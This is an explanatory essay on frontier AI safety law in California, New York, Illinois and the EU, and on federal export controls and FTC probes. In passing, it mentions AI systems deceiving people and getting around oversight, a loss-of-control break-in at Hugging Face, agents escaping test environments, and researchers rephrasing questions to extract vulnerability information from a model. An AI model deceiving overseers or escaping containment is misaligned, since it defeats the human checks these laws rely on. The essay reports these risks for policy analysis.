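State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047, developers would also have needed an outside auditor and a way to shut a model down completely. If a model killed or injured people, its developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it.

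Supporters of the bill mainly cited the risk of misuse in the near future. Employees of leading AI companies wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), and noted that it had no licensing system. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who later co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey, supported it as a practical response to near-term security risks.

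Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction risk a year earlier, so a company could take the risk seriously and still oppose the bill. Anthropic called the amended bill good on balance, according to the sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

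Opponents of SB 1047 had two main objections to its approach. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) complained that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Punishing misuse may deter a fraudster, but it does little to deter a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) objected that safety standards and tests for AI were too undeveloped to support such a law. The second objection has held up better, since by August 2026 models were scoring too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research ability for those tests to be informative.

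Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the claim that states have no role in national security. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models without evidence that they were the dangerous ones, and without considering where people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous. His objection about where people use models is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because someone seeking help with a pathogen could get it from an ordinary chatbot.

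### How disclosure replaced a ban

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group for a report on frontier models. Its three leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047, and Tino Cuéllar, who with Gillian Hadfield had proposed the national register of models. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations.

The committee's analysis makes it possible to trace several provisions to particular judgments about risk:

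- **The definition of catastrophic risk.** The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technology such as search engines already created. SB 53 therefore covers expert-level help with weapons but excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere.
- **Published risk assessments.** The group recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model.
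- **Reports on internal use.** The group warned that capable systems might deceive people and get around oversight, which could happen before release. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months.

The analysis also cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped students without specialized training identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The law's findings credit the working group's report and testimony at legislative hearings. They cite no survey of experts or probability of catastrophe, so there is no sign that any published p(doom) shaped the law.

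Disclosure suited a legislature that did not know how large the risk was. The analysis quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be unnecessary and late ones may come after the damage. A reporting law imposes little burden if the danger is small, and it produces evidence that could justify stricter rules if the danger is large. But it works only if the reports arrive before a catastrophe and someone acts on them.

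Politics also shaped SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, although the working group had stressed independent evaluation. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report.

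With that last change, the final text defines a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, which is one reason OpenAI arguably did not have to report it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that AI companies had made voluntary safety promises and then behaved in ways that "didn't add up to those commitments".

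The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that legislators had not defined "unreasonable risk" or set a probability threshold for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but similarly wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Courts routinely apply words like "unreasonable" in negligence cases, but usually after an accident. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to guess what a court would later decide.

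Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, removed the release ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

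New York's final law is still somewhat stronger than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its costs.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

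| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

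In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger to life must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

### Europe's rules on systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses a broader category, "systemic risk", for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company that disagrees must make its case to the European Commission.

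Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, names four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Because the code names loss of control, the risk has a firmer place in European law than frequent expert warnings alone would give it. Signatories must assess it even if their staff consider it far-fetched. The code also requires them to set in advance the level of each risk they would accept, and not to proceed if a model exceeds it. Meta refused to sign, but the act's own duties still apply to it.

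These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can ask for new safeguards. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

### Who must prove what

| Law | Who first decides whether the risk is acceptable | What the government must show |
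|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | That the model posed an unreasonable risk, or that the developer neglected its other duties |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | That the developer broke its own framework, failed to report or publish something, or misled people |
| EU AI Act | The developer | That the developer broke its duties, or that there is serious concern about a systemic risk |

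None of these laws requires a company to prove to an official that its model is safe before release, as a drug company must for a new medicine. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues recommend licensing that would require such proof.

The state laws also let each company decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing a model with an estimated 1-in-10,000 or higher chance of causing a catastrophe, while another's allows anything below 1 in 100. If both released a model with an estimated 1-in-1,000 chance, only the first, more cautious company could be fined. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains no minimum standard that the new version must meet.

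Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be so unlikely that engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies don't have the failure records that aircraft makers have, so whether a company met a legal limit of one in a million would depend mostly on how optimistic its experts were.

The laws are stricter about honesty. All three states forbid companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could win such a case by comparing what a company published with what its staff wrote in private, without showing how likely a catastrophe was.

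### Export controls and subpoenas

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon researchers had reportedly found that they could get information about software flaws from Fable by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and argued that competitors' models could find them too.

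Dozens of security executives signed a letter against the order. They considered the ability normal in any model that can write secure code. One signer, Chris Wysopal, warned that defenders would lose a tool they needed and objected that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials reached their decision.

Export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, so officials ask who could get access and may keep their evidence secret to avoid helping an attacker. They can act within days, but outsiders cannot check their decisions. This one was hard to interpret because Amazon was both a large investor in Anthropic and a competitor, and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

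In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the government will treat advanced AI largely as a security matter and that much of the task force's evidence may stay classified.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

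Consumer-protection investigators examine what a company promised and whether it was true. If a developer advertised that its agents could not leave a test environment, records of earlier escapes would matter even if none had hurt anyone. California's suit against OpenAI relies on a similar argument. The government gets the information from such an investigation first, and the public may see little of it unless the agency files a complaint or reaches a settlement.

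The two approaches could place conflicting demands on a company. If a developer found that its model could break into a common type of bank software, security officials might want the details kept secret, while consumer-protection officials might ask why customers had not heard about the danger. To address both concerns, the state laws let companies remove sensitive details from what they publish. The states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymous totals.

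Federal officials may also challenge the state laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to contest state AI rules, as a presidential order had directed. Alston & Bird (2026) asks whether forcing companies to publish internal risk assessments violates their right to free speech. If courts ruled that it does, states would lose much of their power to require disclosure, which they chose because it seemed less intrusive than a ban.

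### Who checks the companies' work

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Bribery can cause it, but a more common cause is the regulator's dependence on the industry. If only the companies know how to test their models, officials have to ask them which tests matter and what the results mean.

SB 53 largely turns the companies' existing practices into law, as Anthropic wrote when it supported the bill. That could be a sign of regulatory capture, or some companies may already have had sensible rules and wanted competitors to follow them. The late amendments, which weakened the bill, are better evidence of industry influence. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more. But several industry groups still opposed the weakened bill, and others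 wanted further changes, which suggests they did not write it to suit themselves.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that, without audits, California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the state's next governor.

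Illinois has tried to make its audits independent. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification.

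The auditor mainly checks that a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

There is good evidence from another industry that this arrangement distorts results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Illinois could copy this method, but frontier AI has few large developers and few qualified auditors, many of whom have probably worked for those developers.

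Hadfield, Bengio, Hinton and Lessig were among the signers of *The Merits of SB 813*, a letter supporting another California proposal. The bill would have let the state approve private organizations to set standards and certify AI systems, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. Competing certifiers might attract more technical experts than a government agency could, but they might also compete to be lenient unless the state withdrew approval from those whose certified systems kept failing.

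A public testing agency would not depend on fees from the companies it tests. In his veto message, Newsom looked to the US AI Safety Institute for evidence on national-security risks, but the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and narrowed its mission. In June 2026, officials would have been better able to judge Amazon's findings and Anthropic's reply if they had tested the competing models themselves.

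### Will a government block a release?

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, as did the median superforecaster. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The survey closed two days before the order against Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count that order because the models were already public. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited the Commission's new powers and Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back a Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would keep regulating how people use AI rather than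 restrict releases.

This forecast is compatible with the panel's median estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030. A government could block a model because it might help criminals attack hospitals, without expecting the model to kill a tenth of humanity.
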